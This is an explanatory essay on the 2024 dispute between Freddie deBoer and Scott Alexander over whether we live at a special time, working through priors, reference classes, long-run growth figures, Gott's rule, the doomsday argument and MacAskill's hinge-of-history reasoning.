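# Temporal Copernicanism: Freddie deBoer and Scott Alexander on whether we live at a special time

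## What did deBoer and Alexander disagree about?

In September 2024, the American essayist Freddie deBoer proposed the Temporal Copernican Principle, the rule that we should assume we do not live in a particularly important period of human history unless extraordinary evidence shows otherwise. He aimed it at people who expect artificial intelligence to transform the world soon. One of the people he named, the blogger Scott Alexander, replied that deBoer had counted the wrong thing.

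DeBoer is a writer and academic. Electric Literature's *Fredrik deBoer* lists *The Cult of Smart* (2020) and *How Elites Ate the Social Justice Movement* (2023) among his nonfiction books. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, a blog popular with people who take both the promise and the danger of advanced AI seriously.

The name of the rule comes from cosmology, where the Copernican principle is the assumption that humans are not privileged observers of the universe. Holz, in *Casting aside Copernicus*, explains that an observer anywhere else at this moment should see the same universe as we do at large scales, with the galaxies spread smoothly. But the universe began hot and dense and has thinned out ever since, so an observer ten billion years ago would have had a very different view. Cosmology therefore does not justify treating all moments as alike. DeBoer needed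 a separate argument for human history, and he tried to draw one from probability.

Two terms from probability, "prior probability" and "reference class", recur throughout the exchange, and a train journey can illustrate both. A passenger wakes in the dark on a ten-hour trip and wonders whether the train is on the route's one long bridge, which takes six minutes to cross. With no other information, the Copernican approach is to treat the moment of waking as an ordinary one, which gives a probability of six minutes out of 600, or 1%. This is the prior probability, the probability of a claim before anyone considers the specific evidence for or against it. The minutes of the journey are the reference class, the set of cases among which the passenger counts their own. If the bridge rattles so loudly that half of all awakenings on this line happen there, the passenger should count awakenings instead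 of minutes, and the prior rises to 50%. With either prior, seeing water below the window would settle the question.

### DeBoer's argument

A book review prompted the disagreement. Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote the bestseller *Sapiens*, had a new book, *Nexus*, which according to The Week's summary is about how information technologies have shaped human experience over several millennia. In *Yuval Noah Harari’s Apocalyptic Vision*, Immerwahr questioned whether Harari's alarm about AI helps anyone avoid the dangers. DeBoer's post opens with that review, which readers were sharing by 8 September 2024. Alexander replied on 10 September, so deBoer's post dates from early September.

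In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer went further than the reviewer and called Harari a charlatan who keeps announcing enormous changes in terms too vague for anyone to prove him wrong. He then compared Harari's lifetime with the span of human existence. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, give or take 50,000. DeBoer added another 50,000 years of future, which he considered conservative, for a total of 300,000. Harari might live to 100, and deBoer asked how likely it was that those 100 years would overlap with the most important period in human history.

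He gave Harari's share of the span as ".33%". The correct figure is 0.033%, or one part in three thousand. The slip worked against him, since the right number makes the coincidence look ten times less likely. Alexander pointed it out and did not rest his case on it. (A few lines later Alexander joked about "three-in-a-thousand coincidences", which repeats the wrong figure.)

DeBoer also asked the broader question of how likely a life is to overlap with any particularly important period. The one-in-three-thousand figure doesn't answer this, because it is the chance of overlapping with a single important moment. A hundred-year life has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of overlapping with a randomly placed hundred-year period, or about 1 in 150 if history holds ten such periods. Even with both corrections, the chance is less than 1%. It stays small as long as every century is equally likely to be important,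 and almost everything in the later dispute depends on that condition.

DeBoer foresaw two objections to his argument. The first is that so many people are alive now. He answered that they make up only about 7% of all the humans who have ever lived. The second is the familiar chart on which economic output stays flat for millennia and then rises steeply. He replied that growth fell sharply about fifty years ago, and that the advances of roughly 1830 to 1970, including electrification, sanitation, germ theory and flight, matter far more than the iPhone.

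This second answer weakens deBoer's argument, because it singles out a stretch of 140 years as immensely consequential. That is less than 0.05% of his 300,000 years, and it ended so recently that anyone older than 54 in 2024 had lived in part of it. If important periods were spread evenly across human history, finding one so close to us would be a remarkable coincidence. DeBoer can still consistently say that the special time is over, but it is harder for him to argue that the length of the human past makes a special time near our own improbable.

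Besides the arithmetic, deBoer made a psychological argument. He argued that because we experience the world only through our own consciousness, we readily believe that we and our times are special, just as people once put the Earth at the centre of everything. He suspected that many forecasters need their times to be important because they want to be important themselves. If he is right, a widespread feeling that we live at a special time is weak evidence either way.

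DeBoer conceded that people could live at a special time. But he concluded from all this that anyone who says they do is making an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence, especially when the claim is about a change to civilisation itself and goes beyond politics or ordinary technical growth. He also wrote that in 25, 50 or 500 years, people will almost certainly not look back on the 2020s, or on the first half of the century, as a key inflection point.

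### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, accepted deBoer's method for events that happen regardless of what people are doing, such as asteroid strikes. The chance that the largest strike in human history falls within a given lifetime is about 0.03%. He argued that other events depend on the number of people alive or the pace of technical and economic progress, both of which have been much higher in recent times. A new doomsday weapon, for example, was far more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in the century from 184,500 to 184,400 BC.

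Alexander offered two historical checks on the assumption that major events are equally likely to happen in any year. He suggested that humanity came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. The biggest climate shock of the past 300,000 years is also happening now. If the assumption were right, the timing of each event would be an astonishing coincidence.

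The examples Alexander used as checks are less exact than they look. In the version he e-mailed to subscribers, he called the Petrov incident the nearest humanity had come to "annihilation"; on the blog he wrote "self-annihilation". Russell Standish, a programmer who answered the e-mail on a discussion list, objected that the eruption of the Toba volcano some 70,000 years ago had cut humanity to near extinction, and that several ice ages had buried large parts of the planet. Alexander considered Toba overrated. In a footnote on climate, he conceded that a larger shift took place about 130,000 years ago, though over several thousand years, and claimed with confidence only that today's is the biggest of the past few millennia. Even with those limits, the examples support his argument, because dangers that people create arrive with the technology to create them, and AI, if it is a danger, belongs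 with nuclear weapons rather than asteroids. The examples do not show how likely any such danger is.

Alexander's second point was that the prior is not tiny when calculated properly. He estimated a roughly 30% chance that a given lifetime would include a change on the scale of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. He was tentative about the number, writing in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that it would be a new and interesting result if it was right, and that if it was wrong, he would enjoy having hundreds of readers work out the correct one.

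Alexander then argued that priors matter less than deBoer supposed. The prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but a newborn who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should drop that number at once. DeBoer's own concession commits him to something similar, because he accepts that extraordinary evidence can override the prior. They disagree about how low the prior is, and so about how much evidence is needed to override it.

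### DeBoer's answer

DeBoer responded soon afterwards in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*. He still argued that we are "definitionally" more likely to live in ordinary times than in extraordinary ones, and that consciousness inclines us to overstate our own importance. He did not defend the figure of 300,000 years or the share he had derived from it.

Extraordinary periods are "definitionally" rare among periods, but it does not follow that few people live in them. Similarly, cities take up a small part of most countries' land, but in many countries most of the population lives in one. A reader commenting on deBoer's first post challenged the definition itself, arguing that every recorded century was eventful, so turning points are the normal condition of history and living through one is not improbable.

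DeBoer's new objection was better. He wrote that under Alexander's scheme, someone in the 1810s, the 1860s or the 1910s had as much reason as we have to think their times extraordinary, yet Alexander seems to believe that the present matters more.

Alexander could accept part of this. Those earlier people would have been right to expect great change. Factories and steam power were remaking Britain in the 1810s, and deBoer himself, in a footnote, imagined an American carried forward from 1910 to 1960 who finds plumbing, electric light, cars and television in ordinary homes and a world "utterly transformed". If all three generations could correctly have expected great change, their example is a weak reason not to expect it now.

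The objection does work against a stronger belief, that our time matters more than all the others. At most one generation can be right about that. A method of counting that gives the 1910s and the 2020s similar odds provides no reason to favour the 2020s, so anyone who does favour them has to argue from facts about AI. This also helps Alexander, because the count provides no evidence against the 2020s.

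In the rest of his answer, deBoer argued for a milder claim. He cited the slowdown in growth since about 1970 as a reason to doubt that progress will climb exponentially forever, and he listed things he does not expect, such as uploaded minds, colonies around other stars and eternal life. But he also had no doubt that gene editing will "fundamentally transform many elements of human life" in a hundred years, the same span he had assumed for Harari's lifetime. Someone could agree with everything in this second post and still think that a child born today will see enormous change. The post rules out a break that would deliver us from the ordinary burdens of life. By 2025, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer was describing his claim even more mildly, as a gentle suggestion that we should distrust the impulse to believe we live in the most important time in history.

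### Four meanings of a special time

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "special" and similar words. Both writers switch between four claims about the present, and an argument for or against one may not apply to the others.

| Claim about our time | deBoer | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most important period there will ever be | Improbable: one life in 300,000 years, future included | No estimate |
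| It is the most important period so far | No: the advances of 1830–1970 outweigh recent ones | A sizeable share of all technical progress falls within one recent lifetime |
| It contains a change as large as agriculture or industry | Extreme scepticism, reinforced by slower growth since about 1970 | About 30% for any one lifetime |
| It contains human extinction | No argument from counting, though he dismisses AI doom on technical grounds | Perhaps 7%, with many doubts |

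DeBoer's calculation belongs in the top row, since his 300,000 years include the future and only one period in them can be the most important. But his conclusion is much broader, because by the end of the first post he denies that the 2020s will count even as "a key inflection point", and history can have any number of those.

Alexander's estimate starts from the greatest advance "thus far", but an advance can be the greatest so far without being the greatest ever, just as athletes can break the same record every decade. He then turned to the singularity, which many people understand as the moment when machines begin to improve themselves beyond human control. Alexander used a tamer definition from the economist Robin Hanson, an economic change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought 30% was reasonable for a change of that size, but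 added that the Industrial Revolution falls well short of what people usually mean by a singularity. Other readers thought the information age already qualifies, which would leave nothing to predict. DeBoer would be unlikely to agree that it qualifies, given his low opinion of the iPhone.

DeBoer's low number and Alexander's high one can both be true, because they are probabilities of different events. Suppose each hundred-year lifetime has a 30% chance of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, and humanity lasts another 50,000 years at that rate. That makes 500 lifetimes and about 150 such changes. The chance that the largest of them falls in the first lifetime is one in 500, or 0.2%. A constant rate over 50,000 years isn't a realistic forecast, but the example shows that a person can think a new industrial revolution is fairly likely in their lifetime and still think it very unlikely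 that ours is the most important century of all.

Extinction fits deBoer's framework worst. By adding 50,000 future years to the human span, he assumed that nobody alive today will see humanity end, so his count can't be evidence for that, and he didn't use it as such. Alexander attributed to him an argument from absurdity about an apocalypse arriving tomorrow, but deBoer's post contains no such passage. The post is about revolutionary change, which people might survive and even enjoy. Alexander's own 7% is the share of all humans so far who are alive now, and so the share who would witness the end if it came tomorrow. He wasn't sure whether it is also the chance that the end will come in our lifetime, and he suspected that the answer lay in the doomsday argument, which uses our place in the order of human births to estimate how long humanity is likely to last.

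## How likely is a great change in any one lifetime?

If great changes come at random over the years, deBoer is right that any one lifetime has only a tiny chance of containing one. But if they come with technical progress, a modern lifetime has a much higher chance, because most people in the past saw very little progress.

### Years, people and progress

Alexander sorted events into three kinds. Asteroid strikes are equally likely in any year. Great playwrights are spread evenly across everyone who has ever lived, so the chance that the greatest of them is alive today equals the share of those people who are alive today, about 7%. He argued that inventions, new weapons and economic revolutions are spread evenly over technical and economic progress, so each equal step forward has the same chance of bringing the biggest one.

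Alexander said he loosely based this on an argument by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, but did not say which. Ord had taken a similar approach in 2019, after the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) argued in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that ours is extremely unlikely to be that time. Ord proposed measuring time by lives lived instead of years. A century is one two-thousandth of the 200,000 years our species has existed. But Ord estimated that about one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by his measure the next century counts for about a twentieth. Ord did not count by economic progress, which appears to be Alexander's own addition.

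The 7% matches an estimate by the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives about 117 billion births and just under 8 billion people alive in 2022, or 6.8%. The demographers started with two people in 190,000 BC and assumed steady growth between a few benchmark dates. Nearly half of the births they count come before the year 1, a period with almost no data, and they concede that they may have undercounted. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* calls 117 billion far too low. But even with a total of 150 billion, the living would make up about 5.5%.

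The choice of whom to count matters more. PRB puts average life expectancy for most of human history at about ten years, so a large part of the 117 billion died as children and never had the chance to write or invent anything. Counting only adults would give the present a bigger share. Alexander also pointed out that a life spans many years, and guessed that about 10% of all humans will have been alive at some point during deBoer's. His guess is about right, and perhaps a little low, since PRB's figures imply that someone born in 1950 had already been alive at the same time as 9.9% of all humans by 2022.

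Alexander measured progress by world output, which he put at $40 trillion a year in 1981, when deBoer was born, and $120 trillion in 2024, after inflation. Two-thirds of today's output was therefore added in deBoer's lifetime. Alexander thought this measure overstated recent progress. A new tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 adds more corn than the Agricultural Revolution did by raising it from 10 to 100, but the Agricultural Revolution was the greater advance. So he switched to a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts the same, and estimated that about 20% of all growth happened in deBoer's lifetime.

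The dollar amounts depend on which year's prices are used. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, for instance, uses 2021 prices and extends World Bank figures backwards from 1990 with historians' growth rates. The shares depend only on the tripling, which is believable. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, De Long (1998) estimates that world output grew 1.9-fold between 1980 and 2000, so growth of about 2% a year since then would complete the tripling.

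Because deBoer had said that technical progress slowed around 1970, Alexander also tried total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amount of labour and capital cannot explain. He estimated by eye from a chart that about 35% of the absolute rise in TFP and 15% of the logarithmic rise had happened during deBoer's lifetime.

These shares are rough, but there is good reason not to measure by calendar years. In *Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) puts the growth of technology at under 3% per century before the year 200, 8% per century from 800 to 1600, and 2% per year today. At those rates, one modern year brings as much proportional progress as 67 ancient ones.

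### From 15% to 30%

Alexander estimated a 15% chance that the greatest single advance so far falls in deBoer's lifetime. On the blog he called this his best guess, but in the original e-mail he had called it conservative. Clark (2024) forwarded that e-mail to a discussion list under the title *Fwd: Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*.

He then doubled the 15% to about 30%, reasoning that a change on the scale of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution has happened twice. Doubling slightly overstates the chance because it double-counts lifetimes that contain both revolutions. If each has a 15% chance of falling in a given lifetime, the chance that both miss it is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, which leaves 28% for at least one. The same formula gives very different answers for other units.

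| What great changes keep pace with | Share in one lifetime | Chance of at least one of two revolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.033% | 0.07% |
| People | 7% | 13.5% |
| TFP, logarithmic | 15% | 28% |
| World output, logarithmic | 20% | 36% |
| World output, absolute | 67% | 89% |

Measuring in logarithmic TFP instead of years raises the answer about 400-fold, far more than anything else in the table does. The choice of unit depends on what one thinks causes revolutions. If inventions build on earlier inventions and need people with the time and tools to make them, years are the wrong unit. Choosing between people and progress as the unit is harder, but it changes the answer only by a factor of two or three.

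Both revolutions are over, and neither fell in deBoer's lifetime. To turn the 28% into a forecast for the next lifetime, Alexander has to assume that that lifetime will bring as much progress as the last one did, and that two past cases are enough to establish a rate.

Two cases are very weak evidence for any particular rate. If revolutions arrive at random as progress accumulates, a record of two is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average of 0.24 to 7.2 over the same stretch. The chance of a revolution in a lifetime with 15% of the progress could then be anywhere from 4% to 66%. Alexander checked his estimate by noting that the Industrial Revolution happened three or four lifetimes ago, about the gap one would expect from a 30% chance per lifetime. But that is only one gap, and the previous one, between farming and industry, lasted more than a hundred lifetimes. It fits his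 rate only because progress was so slow in those centuries.

### Where the count begins

A share of all progress also depends on the date you start counting from, and Alexander didn't give one. De Long's 1998 paper has world output figures going back a million years, so we can work out which start date would produce Alexander's 20%. The table uses the version of De Long's series closest to ordinary GDP, with output assumed to have tripled since 1981.

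| Count begins in | World output then (billions of 1990 dollars) | Share of logarithmic growth since 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 650 | 24% |
| 1500 | 218 | 19% |
| Year 1 | 69 | 16% |
| 10,000 BC | 1.4 | 10% |
| 300,000 BC | 0.34 | 9% |

The ancient figures are close to guesswork. De Long multiplied population estimates by output per person, and for the years before 1820 he inferred output per person from how fast the population was growing. Even so, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, names only De Long's work and the Maddison Project as serious attempts at long-run estimates. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had modelled such figures conceded that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may be no better than informal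 debate. But errors in the ancient figures have little effect on a logarithmic share. If the output for 300,000 BC were wrong by a factor of ten, the last row would still lie between about 8% and 11%.

Alexander doubles his share to account for two revolutions, but he took that share from a period with only one. His 20% fits a count that begins around 1550, after the first revolution. His TFP figures also fit a period too short to include both. A lifetime can hold 35% of the absolute rise in TFP and 15% of the logarithmic rise only if TFP rose roughly thirteenfold over the whole period, which takes about two centuries at 1.3% a year.

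There are two consistent ways to calculate the chance. It is 20% counting from 1550, with one revolution and a 20% share, and 19% counting from 10,000 BC, with both revolutions and a 10% share. With TFP and one revolution, it is 15%.

Correcting for a full lifespan raises the estimate again. DeBoer was only 43 in 2024, and most people in rich countries can expect to live much longer. At the same pace of growth, an 80-year life would contain progress equal to 19% of the total since 10,000 BC, and the chance would be about 35%. If world growth slowed to 1.5% a year, the chance would be 21%. Alexander's 30% is therefore a reasonable middle figure, though it depends on the effects of the start date and the length of life cancelling out.

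### What Hanson meant by a singularity

Robin Hanson, whose definition of the singularity Alexander borrowed, divides history into eras, each with its own rate of growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he counted fire, writing, computers and plastics as ordinary innovations because each barely changed the growth rate of its era. Only the innovations behind farming and industry started new eras. He called these transitions between eras singularities, and wrote that the next would be at least the third, "and perhaps the fifth, depending on how you count".

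With four past cases instead of two, the formula gives 48%. Readers of Astral Codex Ten proposed fire, writing and the domestication of animals as further cases. One reply was that fire came before human history in the sense Alexander meant, and that domestication was part of farming. Hanson's stricter test would exclude writing too, as well as the information age unless growth rates jump.

A bigger difficulty is that the 15% was for "the most exciting advance", and Hanson's singularity is far more drastic. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quoted, Hanson calculated that another switch like the last two would speed up growth between 60- and 250-fold. A world economy that now doubles every 15 years would then double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson wrote "from a week to a month", which is faster than his own multipliers allow.) Someone could therefore give a 30% chance to an invention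 as important as the steam engine and a lower chance to Hanson's singularity.

The two revolutions may also not have been separate events. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* explains that the record could show distinct modes of growth or one long acceleration, in which more people had more ideas and those ideas helped feed still more people. De Long cites a calculation by the economist Michael Kremer that until 1950 the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which fits the second reading. If that reading is right, there aren't two separate cases to count, so the formula doesn't apply.

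Even if the 30% estimate is right, it covers any change large enough to count. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten observed that a few decades ago most people would have bet on nuclear energy as the next great change. The more candidates there are, the smaller AI's share of the 30%.

### The near misses

Alexander may have chosen his historical checks, the nuclear false alarm of 1983 and present-day climate change, because they were recent. He could have looked at plagues, most obviously the Black Death, or at volcanic eruptions such as Toba, which his critics brought up.

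Both of his records are also open to dispute. One commenter argued that a nuclear war in the 1980s would have killed a smaller share of humanity than the Black Death, since few warheads would have fallen on Africa, India or South America. Others replied that billions of people there depend on trade with the countries that would have been destroyed. The climate record depends on whether "biggest" means largest or fastest. Temperature changes in the ice ages were larger, but another commenter calculated that the world has warmed by about 0.015°C a year since 1974, three times the pace of an ice-age swing of 10°C in 2,000 years. A sceptic answered that tree rings and similar evidence smooth out short spikes, so an earlier jump as fast as ours might not show up.

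The assumption that such records fall evenly over the years is untenable even if the examples were chosen selectively. If it were true, the worst event of any one kind would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of falling in the 43 years since deBoer's birth. Someone who searched through a hundred unrelated kinds of disaster would have only a 1.4% chance of finding even one whose worst event fell in that period. The nuclear example is therefore enough to count against the assumption, and replacing 1983 with the Cuban Missile Crisis, as Alexander allowed, moves that example back only twenty years.

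This shows only a little, though, because no nuclear near miss could have happened before 1945, so the worst one had to be recent. The worst plagues and eruptions, which need no advanced technology, happened longer ago, as Alexander's division into three kinds would suggest. The checks count against using calendar time as the unit, but they give no reason to prefer progress to people, or 30% to 13.5%.

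### The slowdown since 1970

DeBoer's best evidence against a coming revolution is that progress has already slowed. In his reply to Alexander, he relied on the economist Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, which compares the American economy from 1870 to 1970, sector by sector, with the weaker decades since. Besides his time traveller from 1910, deBoer imagined one who goes from 1960 to 2010 and finds only better versions of the same refrigerators, cars and televisions.

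Some of deBoer's figures look different on a logarithmic scale. Infant deaths in the United States fell from about 150 per thousand births in the 1910s to 26 in 1960 and 6 in 2010. The first drop saved 124 babies per thousand and the second only 20, so deBoer is right that the earlier change meant more to families. In proportion, however, the rate fell almost sixfold in the first period and more than fourfold in the second, a much smaller slowdown. But plumbing and electric light could spread to nearly every home only once, and the refrigerators of 2010 were a smaller change than the first ones on any scale.

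The slowdown Gordon describes is also specific to the United States. De Long's figures show world output per person rising 1.8-fold from 1920 to 1960 and 2.2-fold from 1960 to 2000. Much of that later growth came from poorer countries adopting existing technology, so it is weak evidence that invention kept up its pace. But someone who first got electricity in 1985 still experienced the great change after 1970.

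The slowdown lowers Alexander's estimate less than deBoer supposed. Alexander's 15%, which deBoer accepted for the sake of argument, is a share of the TFP growth that actually happened, in slow decades as well as fast ones, so the slowdown has already lowered it from the 20% that world output gave. The slowdown could be a stronger objection to the assumption that the next lifetime will match the last. If TFP grows half as much, the share falls to 7.5% and Alexander's formula gives 14%, about the same as a count by people. Even that growth would be fast by historical standards, since half of DeLong's modern rate is still about 13 times the rate from 800 to 1600.

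DeBoer's argument is strong against people who extend an exponential curve forever. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that simple extrapolation from the distant past would predict enormous acceleration this century, but growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the trend. Alexander's estimate doesn't depend on the curve continuing. A revolution in Hanson's sense is a break from the existing growth rate, so slow growth beforehand doesn't rule one out. Growth was even slower before the Industrial Revolution. David Roodman, who modelled long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, noted that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. He thought the current slowdown might be different, but that no one could be sure.

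## What does our place among all humans, past and future, tell us?

Alexander calculated that if humanity ended tomorrow, about 7% of all the people who have ever lived would be alive to see it, which would make being in the last generation no stranger than being born in North America. He left open how likely humanity is to end in our lifetime.

The 7% figure applies only if humanity ends now. If humanity lasts for millions of years and trillions more people are born, those alive today will be a tiny share of the total, and none of them will see the end. Similarly, if a museum closed for good this afternoon, perhaps one in a thousand of all its visitors would be inside, but a visitor couldn't use that share to work out how likely the museum was to close this afternoon.

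To get further, people have turned to anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from being a particular observer at a particular place and time.

### Gott's rule

The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a simple method in *Nature* in 1993. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves quotes Gott's story of how he thought of it. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being somewhere in the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that middle half, the Wall would have three times its present age still to go, or 24 years. At the end of it, the Wall would have a third of its present age to go, or two years and eight months. It came down 20 years later. (One success for a forecast made with 50% confidence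 is weak evidence for the method.)

To derive the general rule, suppose something has lasted for a time T and our position in its whole span is random. It will end within a further time t only if we are already past the fraction T/(T + t) of the span. The probability of that is 1 − T/(T + t), or t/(T + t).

If humanity is 300,000 years old, its chance of ending in the next century is 100/300,100, or 0.03%. With deBoer's central figure of 250,000 years, the chance is 0.04%. Gott used 200,000 years and concluded, with 95% confidence, that we have between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left.

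We can also measure our position in births. Alexander tried calculations of this kind and sometimes got more than 7%, but he didn't publish them because he doubted he was doing them correctly. The following calculation is ours. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that 117 billion people have been born so far. About 130 million babies are born each year, and that number will probably fall, so 12 billion is a reasonable guess for the next hundred years. The rule then gives 12/(117 + 12), or about 9%. The result falls to 6% if births average only 80 million a year, and to 7% if 150 billion people have already been born.

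So the same rule gives 0.03% if we count years and 9% if we count births, and births are the better unit for dangers that people create. But the rule has a more fundamental problem than the choice of unit.

Caves objected that Gott applied his rule to almost anything, regardless of what else he knew about it. If you learn that a stranger is celebrating her 50th birthday, the rule gives her a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Gott applied the rule to himself at 46 and predicted with 95% confidence that he would live between 1.2 and 1,806 more years.

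Caves (2008) explained where the reasoning fails in a sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age*. Before we know how old something is, there is a 50% chance that it has more time ahead than behind. Once we learn its age, we should rule out every shorter total lifespan and keep our earlier beliefs about the longer ones. This leads to Gott's rule only if we already believed that the chance of reaching a given age halves whenever the age doubles. That belief is reasonable for something with no identifiable time scale, but humanity has several, since biologists know roughly how long mammal species last, and nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. The 9% is a starting point for someone who knows nothing about the dangers, but we know a good deal about them.

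### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed a version that makes the prior beliefs explicit. Suppose either 120 billion or 120 trillion people will ever live, and we initially give the smaller total a probability of 1%. About 117 billion have been born already, so at the present birth rate, the smaller total would mean humanity ends in roughly 25 years.

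Our place in the order of births affects these odds differently under two rules that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) quotes his definitions. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the actual observers in your reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses with more observers.

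| | 120 billion people in total | 120 trillion people in total |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1% | 99% |
| Chance of having any particular birth rank | 1 in 120 billion | 1 in 120 trillion |
| Probability with SSA alone | 91% | 9% |
| Probability with SIA added | 1% | 99% |

The doomsday argument uses SSA alone. A birth rank near 117 billion is a thousand times more probable if the total number of humans is small than if it is a thousand times larger. That turns prior odds of 1 to 99 for the smaller total into 1,000 to 99, or a probability of 91%. Adding SIA first multiplies the odds of the larger total by a thousand, because a thousand times as many people would exist. Our birth rank then divides those odds by a thousand, which returns the probability of the smaller total to 1%.

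Caves corrects Gott in the same way. He treats long-lasting things as more likely to be in progress when someone happens to look, which exactly cancels the effect of finding them at an early stage.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) can lead to absurd predictions. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagined a case in which humanity will last for many more generations unless someone is dealt ten royal flushes in a row. If enough people would live in those later generations, the doomsday argument implies that we should expect the royal flushes.

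SIA has a problem too, which Bostrom illustrated with a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when the philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely. Anyone who uses SIA to escape the doomsday argument has to explain why the philosopher is wrong or accept that the experiment is pointless.

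The forecast also depends on the reference class, which could be all humans, all living creatures or only the people who have heard of the doomsday argument. Another commenter quoted the physicist Sean Carroll, who said he was plainly not a random sample of humanity, since most people are not called Sean. Carroll allowed that the reasoning might work if every generation were much like the last, but generations now are changing very fast.

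Alexander replied that the choice of class matters less than it seems. If you estimate the average temperature of the United States from one random place, your answer depends on the place but will usually be roughly right. He added that we can use different classes to answer different questions, such as when humanity will end and when California will. This second reply creates a problem for the argument, because a class can also end without a catastrophe. If our descendants change so much that they no longer belong in it, a correct prediction that the class will soon end would not be a prediction of extinction.

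### Is anyone's birth a random draw?

In the comments, Alexander used his own birthday to defend the reasoning. He was born at 11:30 in the morning on 7 November 1984. If he didn't know how long a day was, he could assume he was born about halfway through one and guess 23 hours. The same method gives 14 days for a month, 622 days for a year and eight years for a decade. Each guess is within a factor of about two of the truth, and he argued that the method should work equally well for estimating how long humans exist.

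One reader answered that nobody's birth is a random draw from history. Alexander's parents could have had him at a different hour, but not in the Stone Age or in the year 10,000. The reader also doubted that good guesses show the method is sound. In a world where everyone was born at 11:30, Alexander would make the same good guess about the length of a day, even though the hour of his birth would not be random. Doubling the number of letters in "inflation", which is nine, gives a month of 18 days, a better estimate than the one Alexander got by doubling.

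Another reader noticed that Alexander had applied his method to time, while the doomsday argument uses birth order. The two give very different forecasts for humanity.

A defender of the doomsday argument can use the random draw to represent ignorance, as it does for the passenger who wakes on a dark train, without believing in a literal lottery of souls. But the passenger knows how long the journey is and could have woken at any point on it. Alexander's birthday example works similarly, because we know independently that babies are born at all hours and in all months. We have no such record for the whole of human history, which includes the part that hasn't happened. We know our birth rank, but it would be the same whether billions or quadrillions of people came after us. The birthday example shows that the method works where births are known to be spread out, and the critics deny that this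 condition holds for history as a whole.

### The hinge of history

William MacAskill has examined an argument similar to deBoer's, but more carefully. The philosopher Derek Parfit had written that we live during "the hinge of history", the dangerous few centuries that humanity must survive before it can spread through the galaxy. MacAskill turned this into a testable claim that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He measured influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it for later.

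Using SSA, MacAskill reasoned that if a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the prior probability is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more probable if someone is in that group than if they are not. By comparison, he wrote, a good medical trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about three.

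He thought the claim was not just improbable but "fishy", like a pack of cards that comes out in perfect order. Any order of a shuffled pack is extremely improbable, but a perfect one makes us suspect that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, if we seem to be at the hinge of history, we should suspect our reasoning. Here he makes deBoer's psychological point more carefully. We notice the events around us more easily than those of the distant past or future, and people who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to believe that the danger is high. His historical example is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states, calling it the one moment in ten thousand ages. The example is awkward because Qin did unify China, and Li Si had good reason to think the moment important even if he overrated it.

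MacAskill added an inductive argument, which doesn't depend on the prior. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of most threats to humanity and held moral views that we now deplore. That person would have done better to pass resources on to us. Knowledge has grown since, and if it keeps growing, our successors will be able to use resources better than we can.

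Toby Ord had already rejected the prior in his reply to MacAskill's original post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* Ord argued that extinction, or a permanent takeover by one set of values, can happen only once, so early periods are more likely than late ones to contain it. If such an event has an unknown but constant chance in each period, and it hasn't happened in n periods, a standard formula puts the chance for the next period at roughly 1/n, and a variant of the formula gives half that. Counting by lives, Ord got 5% or 2.5% for the next century, and he noted that Gott's method leads to the same kind of prior.

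MacAskill replied that the formula would have given the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. Ord agreed that this would be absurd, but said he wouldn't use the formula for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. That seems a good answer for extinction, but a weaker one for influence in MacAskill's sense, which also depends on how well people understand what they are doing.

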